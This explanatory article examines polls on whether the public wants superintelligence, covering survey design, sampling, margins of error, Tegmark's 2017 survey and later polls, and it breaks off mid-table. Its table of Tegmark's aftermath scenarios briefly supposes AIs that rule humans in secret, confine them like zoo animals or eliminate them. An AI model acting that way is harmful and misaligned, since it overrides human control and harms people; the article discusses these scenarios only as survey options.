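# Public preferences about superintelligence and long-term futures: what survey respondents said they wanted

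## What is superintelligence, and how do surveys ask what people want from it?

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence (AI) far more capable than the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Nobody has built it yet, though several companies have said they intend to. Since 2017, pollsters, campaign groups and academics have asked the public, and sometimes AI researchers, whether they want superintelligence to exist, who should control it, and what future they would choose. Much of this polling has taken place in the United States.

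*Superintelligence survey* (Tegmark, 2017) was open to anyone who wanted to answer, and it presented a short argument along with its question. Max Tegmark is a physicist and a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce extreme risks from technology. He reasoned that intelligence has given people most of what they value in civilisation, so machine intelligence could give them more. He added that some people fear the machines would take control, and doubt that the machines' goals would match human ones. Later pollsters have mostly kept both halves of that argument but changed almost everything else about the question, including the definition of superintelligence.

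### Definitions

Today's AI is better than people at some intellectual tasks and worse at others. Superintelligence would be far better than people at nearly all of them. Pollsters have used different thresholds for what counts as superintelligence.

Tegmark asked about "general intelligence far beyond human level" and gave no examples. The Future of Life Institute's 2025 poll, run by the public affairs firm Bryson Gillette, was much more specific. Respondents read that "superhuman AI" significantly exceeds the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks (Bryson Gillette, *Opinions on Advanced AI Development*, 2025). They were also given six examples, including outmanoeuvring human organisations in business or war, designing better AI systems, and solving mathematical problems that have gone unsolved for centuries. A machine that could do only the mathematics would not meet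 this definition.

The same respondents also read about "expert-level AI", meaning systems that pursue complex goals on their own and perform as well as skilled human experts across a wide range of tasks. Such a system could run a research project from start to finish or diagnose illness as well as a specialist doctor. Superhuman AI, by contrast, would perform far better than the best experts.

Academics often prefer the term "high-level machine intelligence". *Topline questionnaire*, from a survey published in 2019 by the Oxford-based Center for the Governance of AI, defines it as machines that can do almost all of today's economically relevant tasks better than the median human at each. This standard is lower than it sounds, because the median human cannot draft a binding contract or read a scan for tumours. A machine could meet it on those tasks and still be worse than any professional.

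Two polls from 2026 used looser wording. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reported a second Bryson Gillette poll, which defined superintelligent AI as smarter than humans at nearly everything, including scientific research, strategy and persuasion. Respondents had to guess how much smarter, and than which humans. The AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026), the full questionnaire from a US group that polls on AI and advocates regulation, includes a statement about systems "smarter than humans" but leaves the phrase undefined. Another item concerns systems more powerful than any that exist, a threshold that changes with every new release and that a modest upgrade could meet.

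A person could consistently support high-level machine intelligence and oppose superhuman AI. So if 40% of respondents support the first and 25% support the second, the gap may reflect the different definitions rather than any disagreement. An apparent trend may likewise reflect a change in terms between an earlier poll and a later one.

The text around a definition matters too. Bryson Gillette told respondents that Meta and OpenAI intend to build superhuman AI, and that many researchers think it could follow expert-level AI within months or even weeks. It added that proponents expect "enormous benefits" and critics warn of "extreme risks". The Center for the Governance of AI introduced AI with a few everyday uses, drawn at random from a list that included blocking spam and recommending films. Respondents to the two surveys therefore had quite different pictures of AI in mind when they gave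 their opinions.

### Preference, forecast and policy support

Reports on polls often mix answers about whether people want superintelligence, whether they think it will happen, and what they want the government to do about it.

Researchers use preference questions to find out what people want. For example, the Center for the Governance of AI asked, "How much do you support or oppose the development of high-level machine intelligence?" Respondents answered on a five-point scale or chose "I don't know".

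In a forecast question, people say what they expect. For example, respondents in the same survey estimated the percentage chance that high-level machine intelligence would exist in 10, 20 and 50 years.

Policy questions ask what the government should do. The AI Policy Institute asked likely voters to choose between two approaches. Under "no regulation", AI companies would face no new rules and users would bear all responsibility for illegal activity. Under a "ban", building systems more powerful than today's would be illegal until research had proved them safe.

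The answers can come in any combination. Someone may dread superintelligence, expect it within ten years, and oppose a ban because other countries would ignore it. Someone else may look forward to it and still want the government to test every model first. Yet reports often present the three kinds of answer together. The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), a summary of its own poll, puts all three under a headline about what the public wants: how many people would hold superhuman AI back, how many expect it within five years, and how many favour heavy regulation. Each figure is legitimate, but only the first measures a preference about superhuman AI itself.

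Other questions are easy to mistake for questions about preference. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) covered a poll by AP-NORC, a research centre that the Associated Press runs with the survey organisation NORC. The poll asked about the pace of AI in general, and a person can think AI is moving too fast without objecting to where it is going. The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) measured concern that AI might threaten human survival. The Center for the Governance of AI asked how good or bad high-level machine intelligence would be for humanity in the long run, on a scale that ended at "extremely bad, possibly human extinction". Worry and expected harm are usually strong reasons for a preference, but people can still choose something that worries them, as patients do when they agree to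 an operation.

### Question formats

A forced choice makes the respondent pick between stated alternatives, as in the choice between a ban and no regulation. It stops people from approving of everything, but it also hides whatever the pollster left out. A voter who wanted safety rules and no ban had nowhere to go in that pairing except "not sure". (The AI Policy Institute offered safety rules in separate pairings.)

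An agree/disagree item asks respondents to accept or reject one statement. The AI Policy Institute, for example, asked whether they agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show that they control it. The format's weakness is acquiescence, the tendency to agree with whatever statement a survey offers. The institute asked about three such statements, and agreeing with any of them meant favouring more control, so acquiescence would inflate support for control in all three results. A pollster can check for this by giving half the sample an opposing statement.

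A nonattitude is an answer that someone with no settled opinion makes up on the spot. Questions about superintelligence are prone to nonattitudes because many respondents will have first encountered the idea a minute earlier, in the pollster's description. An "I don't know" option identifies some of these people. About 12% chose it when the Center for the Governance of AI asked about support for high-level machine intelligence. Nobody can tell from the totals how many others guessed.

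### Samples and weighting

The respondents to Tegmark's survey were a self-selected sample who found the survey and chose to take it. Tegmark published it on the Future of Life Institute's website alongside his book *Life 3.0*, so it mostly reached people who already had some interest in the subject, and nobody tried to make the sample representative of a wider population.

Commercial pollsters more often use an opt-in panel, a pool of people who have signed up to take online surveys. They draw a sample from the pool and adjust it to resemble the public. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), the AI Policy Institute's report on its June 2026 poll, names Cint Exchange as the supplier of its panels.

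In a probability sample, every member of the population has a known chance of selection, for instance because the pollster draws home addresses at random from a nearly complete list. This is the strongest design, but it is slow and expensive, and many people refuse to take part. For a May 2026 poll, AP-NORC (2026) reported a recruitment rate of 24.9% and a completion rate of 26.4%, which multiply to a response rate of 6.6%.

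Bryson Gillette reached people for the 2025 poll by text message and through a panel, and described all of them as "randomly selected". But a random draw from a panel excludes adults who never joined it, so that description alone doesn't show that the poll used a probability sample.

Whatever the design, pollsters then apply weighting: they count some respondents more than others so that the sample matches the population on traits such as age and education. Suppose a pollster interviews 1,000 people, of whom 400 have no degree, in a country where 60% of adults have none. Each of those 400 must count as one and a half people, and each of the 600 graduates as two thirds of a person. The mix of education is now right. The price is precision, because the results lean harder on fewer people. Statisticians express the loss as an effective sample size:

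effective n = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

Here the effective sample size is 1,000² / (400 × 1.5² + 600 × (2/3)²), or about 857, so the 1,000 weighted interviews are about as precise as 857 unweighted ones.

Weighting sometimes barely changes the results. In the Center for the Governance of AI's survey, it moved the share of respondents with programming experience from 11.1% to 10.9%. The AI Policy Institute had more to correct. It weighted on gender, race and ethnicity, education, age and vote in the 2024 presidential election, and gave less weight to respondents who failed attention checks.

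Weighting cannot correct for a trait that the pollster did not measure. If people who join online panels are more comfortable with technology than others of the same age, education and politics, weighting on those three traits will not remove that bias. As a check on its method, the institute cites a 2023 survey in which it paid the polling company YouGov to repeat some of its questions and got similar results. This is only partly reassuring, because YouGov's panel also consists of volunteers and could share the same bias.

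### Margin of error

The margin of error is the range within which chance in drawing the sample is likely to move a percentage. For a simple random sample, the standard formula is:

margin of error = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

Here p is the fraction of respondents who gave a particular answer, and n is the number of respondents. The 1.96 sets the confidence level at 95%, which means that if a pollster drew the sample many times, about 95 in 100 results would fall within the margin of the true figure. The margin is largest when p = 0.5, because p(1 − p) is largest there, so pollsters usually quote the margin at that value. Answers near 0% or 100% have smaller margins.

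For n = 2,000 and p = 0.5, the formula gives a margin of error of 1.96 × √(0.25/2,000), or about 2.2 percentage points. Bryson Gillette published the same figure for its 2025 poll, but the real margin was probably wider because the firm weighted the sample and the formula doesn't account for weighting.

For a sample of 1,007, the formula gives a margin of about 3.1 points, but the AI Policy Institute reported 4.2 for a poll of that size. A margin of 4.2 points corresponds to an effective sample of about 545, little more than half the number of interviews. The institute did not explain the difference, but weighting is the likely cause. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026), at the University of Pennsylvania, published the whole calculation for a survey of 1,320 adults. The plain formula gives 2.7 points. The centre reported a "design effect" of 1.67, which is the actual number of interviews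 divided by the effective number. Multiplying 2.7 by the square root of 1.67 gives roughly the 3.48 points that the centre published. With the same correction, Bryson Gillette's margin would have been about 2.8 points.

Smaller groups have larger margins of error. In AP-NORC's May 2026 poll, the margin was 3.8 points for the full sample and 8.7 for independents. The difference between two separate polls also has a larger margin than either poll alone. If each poll has a margin of 3.1 points, the difference has a margin of about 4.4.

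For the 14,866 people in Tegmark's published results, the margin-of-error formula gives 0.8 points. That figure is meaningless, even though it would make this the most precise of the surveys, because the formula measures chance variation in random samples and Tegmark's respondents were volunteers. Adding another 10,000 volunteers would shrink the figure without bringing the results closer to public opinion. Opt-in panels have a milder form of the same problem, since their margins hold only if weighting has made the volunteers answer as a random sample would. Even for a probability sample, the margin leaves out bias and the effects of question wording, and AP-NORC warns that sampling error is only one of many potential sources of error.

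### The main surveys of the public

The research group behind AI Impacts' *Surveys of US public opinion on AI* (2022) had counted 45 high-quality American surveys by January 2024, most of them about AI in general. The Future of Life Institute believed its 2025 poll to be the first large one on public attitudes to building superintelligence and its near relatives. Whether that is right depends on whether high-level machine intelligence counts. These are the surveys that bear most directly on what people want:

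- August 2017: the Future of Life Institute, with Tegmark's book; anyone who chose to take part; 14,866 people in the published results.
- January 2019 (publication): the Center for the Governance of AI, with a full report by Zhang (2019); US adults; 2,000.
- August 2023 (publication): the AI Policy Institute's launch poll, which YouGov conducted, according to the Benton Institute's *Poll Shows Overwhelming Concern About Risks From AI* (2023); registered US voters; 1,000, the figure in Tech Newsday's *Public calls for AI regulation in new survey* (2023).
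- September–October 2025: the Future of Life Institute, through Bryson Gillette; US adults; 2,000.
- June 2026: the AI Policy Institute; likely US voters; 1,007.
- September 2026: Bryson Gillette, on its own account; registered US voters; 1,000.
- November 2026 (publication): the polling firm Blue Rose Research, in Teslo (2026), in *Building an unpopular world*; US adults; slightly more than 2,000.
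- Undated: Blue Rose Research again, on a world in which machines do almost all paid work, in Ramamurti, in *How Americans Feel About a World Without Paid Work*; Americans; 12,000.

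## What did the first surveys, in 2017, ask people to choose between?

Max Tegmark's book *Life 3.0* came out in August 2017, and the Future of Life Institute posted an accompanying survey on its website. Tegmark explained the book's title in a radio interview, Science Friday's *What Would An A.I.-Influenced Society Look Like In 10,000 Years?* (2017). He classed bacteria as life 1.0 because evolution fixes both their bodies and their behaviour. People are life 2.0 because they can learn skills such as Spanish or law but are stuck with the bodies they evolved. Life 3.0 could redesign its body as well as its skills. Tegmark put present-day humans at 2.1 because they have pacemakers and artificial knees, and thought intelligent machines could reach 3.0.

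People reached the survey through the book and the Institute's own channels. In *FLI August, 2017 Newsletter*, Kumar (2017) invited the Institute's subscribers to take it and listed it alongside a podcast, several videos and reviews of the book. Readers passed it on, including Diana, who came across the Institute while reading *Life 3.0* and shared the link in the blog post *Find out where you Stand on Artificial Intelligence*.

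The survey drew "over 50,000 people", according to the Future of Life Institute's *FLI 2017 Annual Report* (2018). That number may include visitors who didn't answer. The published results cover the first 14,866 people who did. They were all volunteers, so the size of the sample doesn't make it representative of any wider population.

Another problem was that the web page on which Tegmark invited people to take part also displayed the results so far, so visitors could see which future was most popular before they voted. Pollsters normally hide the tally until a person has answered, because some people lean towards whichever option is winning.

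### The questions

Tegmark built the survey around the disputes in his book. In a podcast written up in *Transcript* (Davey, 2017), he said that leading AI researchers totally disagree about when, if ever, machines will surpass people at everything, and about what happens afterwards. He said that some researchers, whom he called digital utopians, regard a good outcome as practically guaranteed. Others think machines will never be more than tools, and a third camp, which includes leaders in universities and industry, thinks the result could be either wonderful or very bad.

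The survey opened with the same two disputes: "When, if ever, will AI outperform humans at all intellectual tasks", and would that be a good thing? The first question asks for a forecast, and neither measures a preference. Academics were also collecting forecasts that summer. *High-level machine intelligence*, a chapter of the Center for the Governance of AI's later report, describes a pilot of 13–14 July 2017 on Mechanical Turk, an Amazon site where people do small tasks for pay. The researchers asked Americans about "human-level AI", a different term from the one in their main survey, and got similar forecasts. This offers slight reassurance about comparing forecasts across surveys, but it doesn't show that preferences would be as stable when the definition changes.

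Next, Tegmark set out his short argument for and against superintelligence and asked people whether they wanted it. He attached no conditions, so people could answer yes whether they wanted it next week or only after decades of safety research. Nine days after the survey's publication date, Wilson and Tegmark (2017), in *Discussion Panel*, took questions from researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and Tegmark raised a good objection to this kind of survey question. He called it silly to ask whether someone is for or against AI, since nobody is simply for or against fire, which people want for heating their homes but oppose for arson.

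The question about power was "If superintelligence arrives, who should be in control?" Even people who didn't want superintelligence could answer, because the question was only about what should happen if it arrived. But an answer such as "humans" would be ambiguous, since one person might picture an elected parliament and another the board of the company that built the machine. In the podcast, Tegmark raised the same problem by asking whether the machines should have Donald Trump's goals, Hillary Clinton's or those of the Islamic State. Matt Wilson, the other speaker on the MIT panel, said that societies already hand control to a few supposedly capable people in the belief that they will decide better. He doubted that they do, and suggested that spreading decisions across many people may work better. His argument is a reason to distrust rule by a small committee as well as rule by a machine.

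Tegmark also asked whether people would want an AI helper to be conscious, which he explained as having subjective experience. The alternative was a helper "like a zombie which can at best pretend to be conscious". Philosophers use "zombie" for an imaginary being that behaves exactly like a person and feels nothing, but most people know the word from horror films, and "pretend" suggests deception. A neutral version would have asked whether the helper should have feelings or work without them.

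Even with better wording, the answers would have been hard to interpret. Tegmark said in the podcast that people can switch off an unconscious robot or give it dull chores without guilt, which is a reason to answer no out of kindness. But a machine that only acts as if it feels might be creepy to live with, and he imagined a button for switching between the two modes. He also thought the stakes changed if machines one day replaced humanity. Parents can be proud of children who outlive them, but if the machines felt nothing, nobody would be left to experience anything. So a person could sensibly want an unconscious helper and conscious successors. When his interviewer asked whether he hoped for conscious AI, Tegmark would not commit himself and said people needed to understand consciousness before making irreversible decisions.

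Two broader questions followed: "What should a future civilization strive for?" and "Do you want life spreading into the cosmos?" On the first, Tegmark told his interviewer that conscious beings give the universe its meaning, and that people have not agreed on which values machines should protect. That disagreement is tolerable while no one can impose a single aim on everyone, but it would matter far more if a superintelligence could.

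The question about the cosmos depends on what "life" means. On *Science Friday*, Tegmark said that he disliked definitions that require cells and carbon, and defined life as anything that processes information, keeps its complexity and copies itself, which includes self-copying machines. A person who had read the book might therefore have been answering whether machines should fill the galaxy, while a person who had only followed a link was probably picturing astronauts. Tegmark himself enthusiastically answered yes, and said that this galaxy has more than a billion habitable planets and that there are about a hundred billion other galaxies, nearly all of it lifeless as far as telescopes can show.

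### What the 14,866 people answered

The Institute published the answers as charts and updated them as more people took part. The text beside the charts contains no percentages. Translations of the survey, write-ups from 2017 and 2018, and Tegmark's talks have yielded no reliable figures, and Diana's post points to the results without giving any. The share of respondents who wanted superintelligence and the most popular of the twelve futures therefore remain unconfirmed. Because the totals kept changing, any figure quoted for either would need a dated copy of the chart to support it.

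### The twelve aftermath scenarios

The last question asked people to choose an ideal society from twelve. These were the aftermath scenarios from a chapter of Tegmark's *Life 3.0*, which describe the world after people build superintelligence or fail to. For those who had not read the book, the survey linked to *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017), a one-page guide that describes each scenario in a sentence or two. The guide mentions cyborgs, who are people with machine parts, and uploads, which are human minds running on computers.

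| Scenario | Does superintelligence exist? | Who is in control? | What happens to humans? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Libertarian utopia | Yes, several | No single ruler; property rights keep the peace | They live peacefully beside cyborgs, uploads and superintelligences |
| Benevolent dictator | Yes | The AI, openly | They live under strict rules, and most think this a good thing |
| Egalitarian utopia | Apparently not; the guide mentions none | No ruler named | They live peacefully beside cyborgs and uploads, with a guaranteed income and no property |
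| Gatekeeper | Yes, one | The AI, but only as far as it must to prevent a second superintelligence | They have plenty of slightly less intelligent robot helpers, but technological progress stops short for ever |
| Protector god | Yes | The AI, in secret | The AI makes them as happy as it can while they still feel in charge; many doubt that it exists |
| Enslaved god | Yes, in confinement | The humans who hold it | They gain enormous wealth and technology, for good or ill |
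| Conquerors | Yes | The AI | It gets rid of them by a method they don't even understand |
| Descendants | Yes | The AIs | They die out gracefully and see the AIs as worthy heirs |
| Zookeeper | Yes | The AI | It keeps some of them, who feel like zoo animals |
| 1984 | No | A human surveillance state | They live under surveillance, with some AI research banned |
| Reversion | No | Humans, with no ruler named | They return to a life without modern technology, in the style of the Amish |
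| Self-destruction | No | Nobody | They wipe themselves out by other means, such as nuclear war or engineered disease |

Tegmark's web page introduced the list as twelve accounts of what the coming millennia might bring, and it is a good list for that purpose. But some entries, such as Conquerors and Self-destruction, are odd options for a question about what people want, because hardly anybody would pick them.

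### Names and built-in verdicts

Most of the scenario names imply a judgment. Two call their scenarios utopias, and one is the title of George Orwell's novel about a totalitarian state. "Enslaved god" may be the most slanted, because it describes powerful AI under human control, which many people would endorse under a more neutral name. "Human-controlled superintelligence" would describe the same scenario without suggesting slavery or blasphemy.

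A pollster could measure the effect of the names by showing them to half the respondents and showing the other half the letters A to L instead, with the same descriptions. If Enslaved god did much better as "scenario F", the name had been losing it votes.

Removing the names would not be enough, because Conn also describes how the inhabitants feel. Under the Benevolent dictator, most people regard the AI's rule as a good thing. The humans in Descendants are like proud parents. In Zookeeper they "lament their fate". A vote for the Benevolent dictator is therefore a vote for an AI government that most of its subjects already like, and doesn't show whether the voter would accept one whose popularity was uncertain. A fairer description would cover who makes the rules, who can change them and who can leave, and let respondents decide how they would feel.

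The length of the descriptions also made a difference. The book described both the ideal version of each scenario and its pitfalls, while the guide gave each scenario a sentence or two, usually without the pitfalls. Readers of both voted in the same poll. Ariel Conn, who wrote the guide and interviewed Tegmark for the podcast, told him that the ideal version of each scenario had sounded nice until she reached the pitfalls.

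### Bundled features

Each scenario combines several choices that a person might want to make separately. Someone who likes the guaranteed income in egalitarian utopia would also have to accept uploads and the abolition of property, which would mean losing their home. A vote for the scenario doesn't show which of these features attracted the voter and which the voter merely put up with.

Bundling was worst for people who wanted no superintelligence. Someone might want to leave it unbuilt and otherwise carry on much as now, with hospitals, aeroplanes and elections. Conn's guide rules out superintelligence in three scenarios: 1984, which has a police state; Reversion, where modern technology is lost; and Self-destruction, where everyone is dead. Egalitarian utopia might also qualify, though Conn doesn't say so explicitly, and anyone choosing it would have to give up property.

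Some people did hold roughly this view. Phil Tanny, a commenter on Diana's post, argued that adults limit children's powers because children's judgement is limited, and that adults should accept limits on their own powers for the same reason. Tanny wrote that one failure with a sufficiently dangerous technology would be enough to end civilisation, and that nobody can keep a perfect record for ever. Among the Institute's options, someone who reasoned like this could choose between an Orwellian surveillance state and a return to a pre-technological society like that of the Amish.

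The gap may reflect Tegmark's opinions at the time. He said on *Science Friday* that he did not think people should try to stop technology, and that he thought it impossible anyway. If he was right, an ordinary law or treaty against superintelligence was never realistic, which is a reason to leave it out. But a survey of what people want needs to include popular options even when its author considers them hopeless, because omitting them makes them look unpopular in the results.

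### Assumed feasibility

The survey describes every scenario as if it would work. Superintelligences respect human property, and an enormously powerful AI stays confined. This assumes that someone can get a machine to understand human goals, adopt them, and keep them as it grows more intelligent. In interviews that August, Tegmark described all three as unsolved research problems.

Some respondents will accept such an assumption and pick the world they would most like to live in. Others will avoid Protector god because they expect that actually trying to create it would end in Conquerors. People with identical wishes could therefore vote differently.

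Even when an offer is simple, it can be unclear why people refuse it. *My hobby*, a post by the blogger nablatheta, described putting unusual questions to people at a machine-learning conference and then to the American public. One commenter suggested that practically everyone would want a certain attractive offer if they thought it possible, but that most would just give an annoyed no because they didn't. Another compared the offer to a genie who grants wishes and then twists them. A third thought disbelief was a small factor and that people turn down a life of optional work because work gives them a sense of meaning. A no is a prediction that the offer won't turn out as promised if the first two are right, but a real preference if the third is. The percentages alone are not enough to tell which.

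A pollster could separate the two by asking respondents how much they would like each scenario if it worked exactly as described, and how likely they think it is that an attempt would turn out that way.

### Split votes

When people may choose only one option, similar options take votes from each other. Here is an invented example, in which 100 people vote and seven of the twelve scenarios get nothing:

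| Scenario | Invented votes | Does an AI run society? |
|---|---|---|
| Benevolent dictator | 28 | Yes |
| Egalitarian utopia | 24 | No |
| Libertarian utopia | 22 | No |
| Enslaved god | 16 | No |
| Reversion | 10 | No |

Benevolent dictator wins, and a newspaper could truthfully report that an AI dictatorship is the public's favourite future. But suppose the other 72 people all reject two of its central features, rule by an AI and the strict rules that come with it, and disagree only about what they want instead. Benevolent dictator would then lose 72 to 28 in a head-to-head vote against any of the other four options. Voting theorists call an option that loses every such vote a Condorcet loser.

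How survey writers divide the options can affect which one wins, even if nobody's preferences change. If the two utopias had been a single option, "peaceful coexistence", with the details of property left for later, it might have received 46 votes and won easily. The vote for AI rule may also have been split, because people who were happy for an AI to govern had to choose between a Benevolent dictator who rules openly and a Protector god who hides.

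If each person ranked the twelve scenarios, a pollster could work out the result of every head-to-head contest and would notice a winner that most people disliked. Asking people to tick every scenario they could accept would be quicker and would catch many of the same problems. Neither method would show which feature of a scenario people objected to.

### How a conjoint design would separate the features

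A conjoint design deals with bundling by splitting scenarios into separate features. The pollster gives each feature a few possible values, a computer combines these at random into possible futures, and respondents choose between two futures at a time. Because the features vary independently, the pollster can estimate how much each one matters to respondents.

For the Institute's scenarios, a short version might use five features:

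- Who has the final say: elected humans, or a superintelligence.
- Research towards more powerful AI: continues, or stops by law.
- Surveillance: about as much as today, or constant.
- Property: private, or shared.
- Other technology, such as medicine: keeps advancing, or stays where it is.

Five features with two values each make 2⁵ = 32 possible futures. One of these is the future missing from the original twelve, a world with elected governments, private property, advancing medicine, a legal halt to AI research and no more surveillance than today. Some combinations make sense even though they look strange at first, such as a superintelligence that has the final say and forbids further AI research, which is close to Gatekeeper. The pollster would remove any self-contradictory combinations.

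The basic calculation is a subtraction:

effect of a feature = (share of futures with it that people chose) − (share of futures without it that people chose)

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 1,000 people each compare five pairs of futures, for 10,000 futures in all. They choose 56% of the futures in which AI research stops by law and 44% of those in which it continues, so the effect of the halt is +12 percentage points. They choose 30% of the futures with constant surveillance and 70% of those without it, so the effect of surveillance is −40 points. In this example, people like the halt but strongly dislike the surveillance. A pollster who offered only the 1984 scenario, which combines the two, would have seen it do badly and could easily have concluded that the public opposed a halt.

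The comparison is fair because the computer assigned the features at random, so futures with a halt and futures without one have, on average, the same mix of other features, such as surveillance and property. The same data can also show whether the effect of one feature depends on another. For example, people might tolerate surveillance by an elected government far better than surveillance by a machine.

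In a conjoint survey, a feature can have an effect of +12 points even if most people don't prefer it. If a minority decides every comparison on property alone, while the majority mildly prefers the opposite but usually decides on something else, the average can still favour the minority's view. To find out how many people are on each side, the pollster has to ask directly or analyse each person's choices separately. A conjoint design also still assumes that every future would work as described, unless the pollster adds the chance of failure as another feature.

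### Tegmark's purpose

Tegmark could reply that most of this criticism misses the point of the exercise, which was to start a conversation. "I'm not claiming to have the answers to this, nor should I", he told Conn. He hoped people would talk at parties about the future they wanted, and the Institute set up a website, ageofai.org, where they could post their ideas.

He worried that people think about the future almost entirely in terms of what could go wrong. He liked to compare society to a student who comes in for career advice and, when asked where she wants to be in 10 years, replies that she may have cancer or have been run over by a truck. He said that films about the future are nearly always dystopias, and he complained at MIT that he saw very few serious attempts to work out what kind of future people would like. On the radio, he said he only wanted to get people thinking about the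 future, not to tell them which one to have.

The menu works well for that purpose because people will argue over dinner about an enslaved god, but not about a numbered list of attributes and levels. Exaggerated scenarios also make people face questions that milder ones let them avoid, such as whether they would mind an AI government that made everyone happy.

This defence has limits, because the Institute also counted the votes and published them as a breakdown of "the options people prefer". When it appealed for respondents, it spoke of including as many voices as possible to create a future that benefits as many people as possible, which makes the survey sound like a consultation. Loaded names and missing options do little harm in a discussion prompt, because the people discussing it can object and suggest alternatives. Someone filling in a survey can't do this, so the published results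 don't show their objections. The open invitation at ageofai.org was arguably a better way to find out what people wanted, since they could describe futures that Tegmark had not thought of.

### Broader samples and questions about risk

Other 2017 polls on AI used more conventional samples. *Poll Shows Strong Support for AI Regulation* (Scherer, 2017) discussed a Morning Consult survey, released that April, that asked 2,200 Americans 39 questions about AI. Scherer thought it was perhaps the most wide-ranging public survey on AI so far. It found that 71% supported national regulation of AI and 67% international regulation. Strong supporters of national regulation outnumbered strong opponents by 37% to 4%, even though respondents said they knew little about the subject.

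Morning Consult tried to reach ordinary Americans, while Tegmark mostly reached people who were already interested. But the questions were too different for either set of answers to be used to check the other. Someone could support regulating AI now while hoping for any of the more pleasant futures on Tegmark's list.

If a pollster had put Tegmark's questions to a paid online sample, the respondents would not have just read a book about superintelligence or followed a link from an organisation concerned about it. They would still have been volunteers, with the weaknesses of any opt-in panel.

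A question about how much risk people would accept for the sake of superintelligence would tackle the problem of assumed feasibility head-on, since it makes the chance of failure part of the question. It could follow a method that health economists call the standard gamble. Suppose a person rates the best outcome of superintelligence at 1, human extinction at 0, and a future without superintelligence at some value s in between. If p is the chance that building it ends in extinction, and success is the only other possibility, then building it is worth 1 − p on average. A person who goes by averages should accept the gamble when:

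1 − p > s, which means p < 1 − s

Someone who thinks life without superintelligence would be very good, rating it at 0.95, should accept a risk of up to 5%. Someone dying of a disease that only a superintelligence might cure could rate life without one at 0.6 and accept a risk of up to 40%. Both might have answered yes when Tegmark asked whether they wanted superintelligence, but only the second would accept a 10% risk.

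Real answers are unlikely to be this tidy. Many people have trouble telling a 1% risk from a 0.1% risk when both are hypothetical, and extinction is hard to compare with anything else. The question also differs morally from the medical version, in which patients risk their own lives. A person who accepts a 5% risk of extinction accepts it for everyone else too, including people who would refuse any such risk.

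## Does the public want superhuman AI to be built?

A year after Tegmark's survey of volunteers, two researchers at the Center for the Governance of AI (GovAI) asked a similar question of a sample meant to resemble the American public. In this and later polls, support for building AI has been lower when the AI described was more capable. The share of people who reject building it depends heavily on which answers respondents can choose from.

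### Mixed opinions in 2018

Zhang and Dafoe (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, reported a YouGov survey of 2,000 adults conducted between 6 and 14 June 2018. They asked respondents about high-level machine intelligence, which beats the median human at almost all economically relevant tasks. They told respondents that these tasks include asking the subtle common-sense questions a travel agent would ask, and to ignore tasks that law or custom reserves for humans, such as serving on a jury.

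Of the 2,000 respondents, 31% supported developing such machines and 27% opposed it. Only 8% strongly supported it and 11% strongly opposed it, according to GovAI's *Appendix B*, which has the full questionnaire and results. Another 29% neither supported nor opposed development and 12% didn't know, so the people who took no side were a larger group than either the supporters or the opponents.

The supporters' lead of about four points is also shaky. When both percentages come from the same sample, the margin of error for the gap between them is:

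margin for the lead = 1.96 × √((p₁ + p₂ − (p₁ − p₂)²)/n)

With p₁ = 0.314, p₂ = 0.272 and n = 2,000, the margin of error on the lead is 3.3 points before allowing for weighting. If weighting reduced GovAI's precision as much as it reduced the Annenberg Public Policy Center's in its 2026 survey, the margin would be 4.3 points, slightly more than the lead. "Evenly split" is a fair description of opinion in 2018.

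The same people were more supportive of AI in general, which 41% supported and 22% opposed on the same answer scale. But the order of the questions may explain part of the difference. The question about AI in general came early, after a list of everyday uses. Before the question about high-level machine intelligence, respondents read about an AI arms race between the United States and China, and about half also read a warning from Elon Musk or Stephen Hawking about where AI could lead. GovAI assigned those warnings at random, so a researcher with the raw data could check whether they reduced support for high-level machine intelligence.

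More respondents expected harm from superhuman AI than opposed its development. When Zhang and Dafoe asked about the long-run effect on humanity, 27% expected it to be good and 34% expected it to be bad, including 12% who chose "extremely bad, possibly human extinction". Only 27% opposed development, so at least 7% of adults expected harm but did not oppose it.

Support was higher among men (39%) than women (25%), and among people with computer science or programming experience (45%) than those without (23%). The widest gap was between income groups, with support for development at 47% among people in households earning over $100,000 and 24% among people in households earning under $30,000.

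### Preventing superintelligence in 2023

The AI Policy Institute asked voters about superintelligence by name in September 2023. PC Gamer's *63% of surveyed Americans want government legislation to prevent super intelligent AI* reported that 63% agreed that regulation should aim to prevent it, 16% disagreed and 21% didn't know. YouGov surveyed 1,118 voters online between 2 and 6 September, with a margin of error of 3.2 points, according to the AI Policy Institute's *Overwhelming Majority of Voters Believe Tech Companies Should be Liable for Harm*.

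The two surveys used different questions, so the 27% and 63% figures, recorded five years apart, don't show that opposition rose. Zhang and Dafoe asked whether people supported developing a machine that beats the median human, while the institute asked whether regulation should stop a much more capable one. The institute also used an agree/disagree item, so people's tendency to agree with statements may have raised the 63% figure.

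It is also somewhat unclear what respondents agreed to. PC Gamer quoted a description of the question as being about "delaying" superintelligence, but reported the result as support for preventing it. A voter who wants ten more years of safety research would support a delay but might oppose a permanent ban.

The AI Policy Institute has a stake in the answer, since its press release described its core mission as demonstrating that the public's concerns about AI are valid and that people want regulation. YouGov's involvement is some protection against a badly run survey, but the client chooses the questions. In the same poll, 65% prioritized keeping AI out of the hands of bad actors and 22% prioritized providing its benefits to everyone, a pairing that leaves out anyone who thinks both are possible.

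### The 2025 poll: never, not yet, or go ahead

The Future of Life Institute's poll offered more answer choices. Bryson Gillette surveyed 2,000 adults between 29 September and 5 October 2025 and asked how superhuman AI should be developed, if at all. The poll asked the same question about expert-level AI, which performs as well as skilled human experts.

The firm then sorted the answers into groups. It called people "not bought in" if they said the technology should never be developed, or should be developed only after confirmation that it can be controlled and made safe. People were "bought in" if they said development should go ahead through normal business processes or as quickly as possible. The firm labelled a middle group "ambiguous".

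| Position | Expert-level AI | Superhuman AI |
|---|---|---|
| Never develop it | 17% | 30% |
| Develop it only once it is shown to be safe and controllable | 40% | 34% |
| Ambiguous | 22% | 16% |
| Bought in | 17% | 16% |
| In none of these groups | 4% | 4% |

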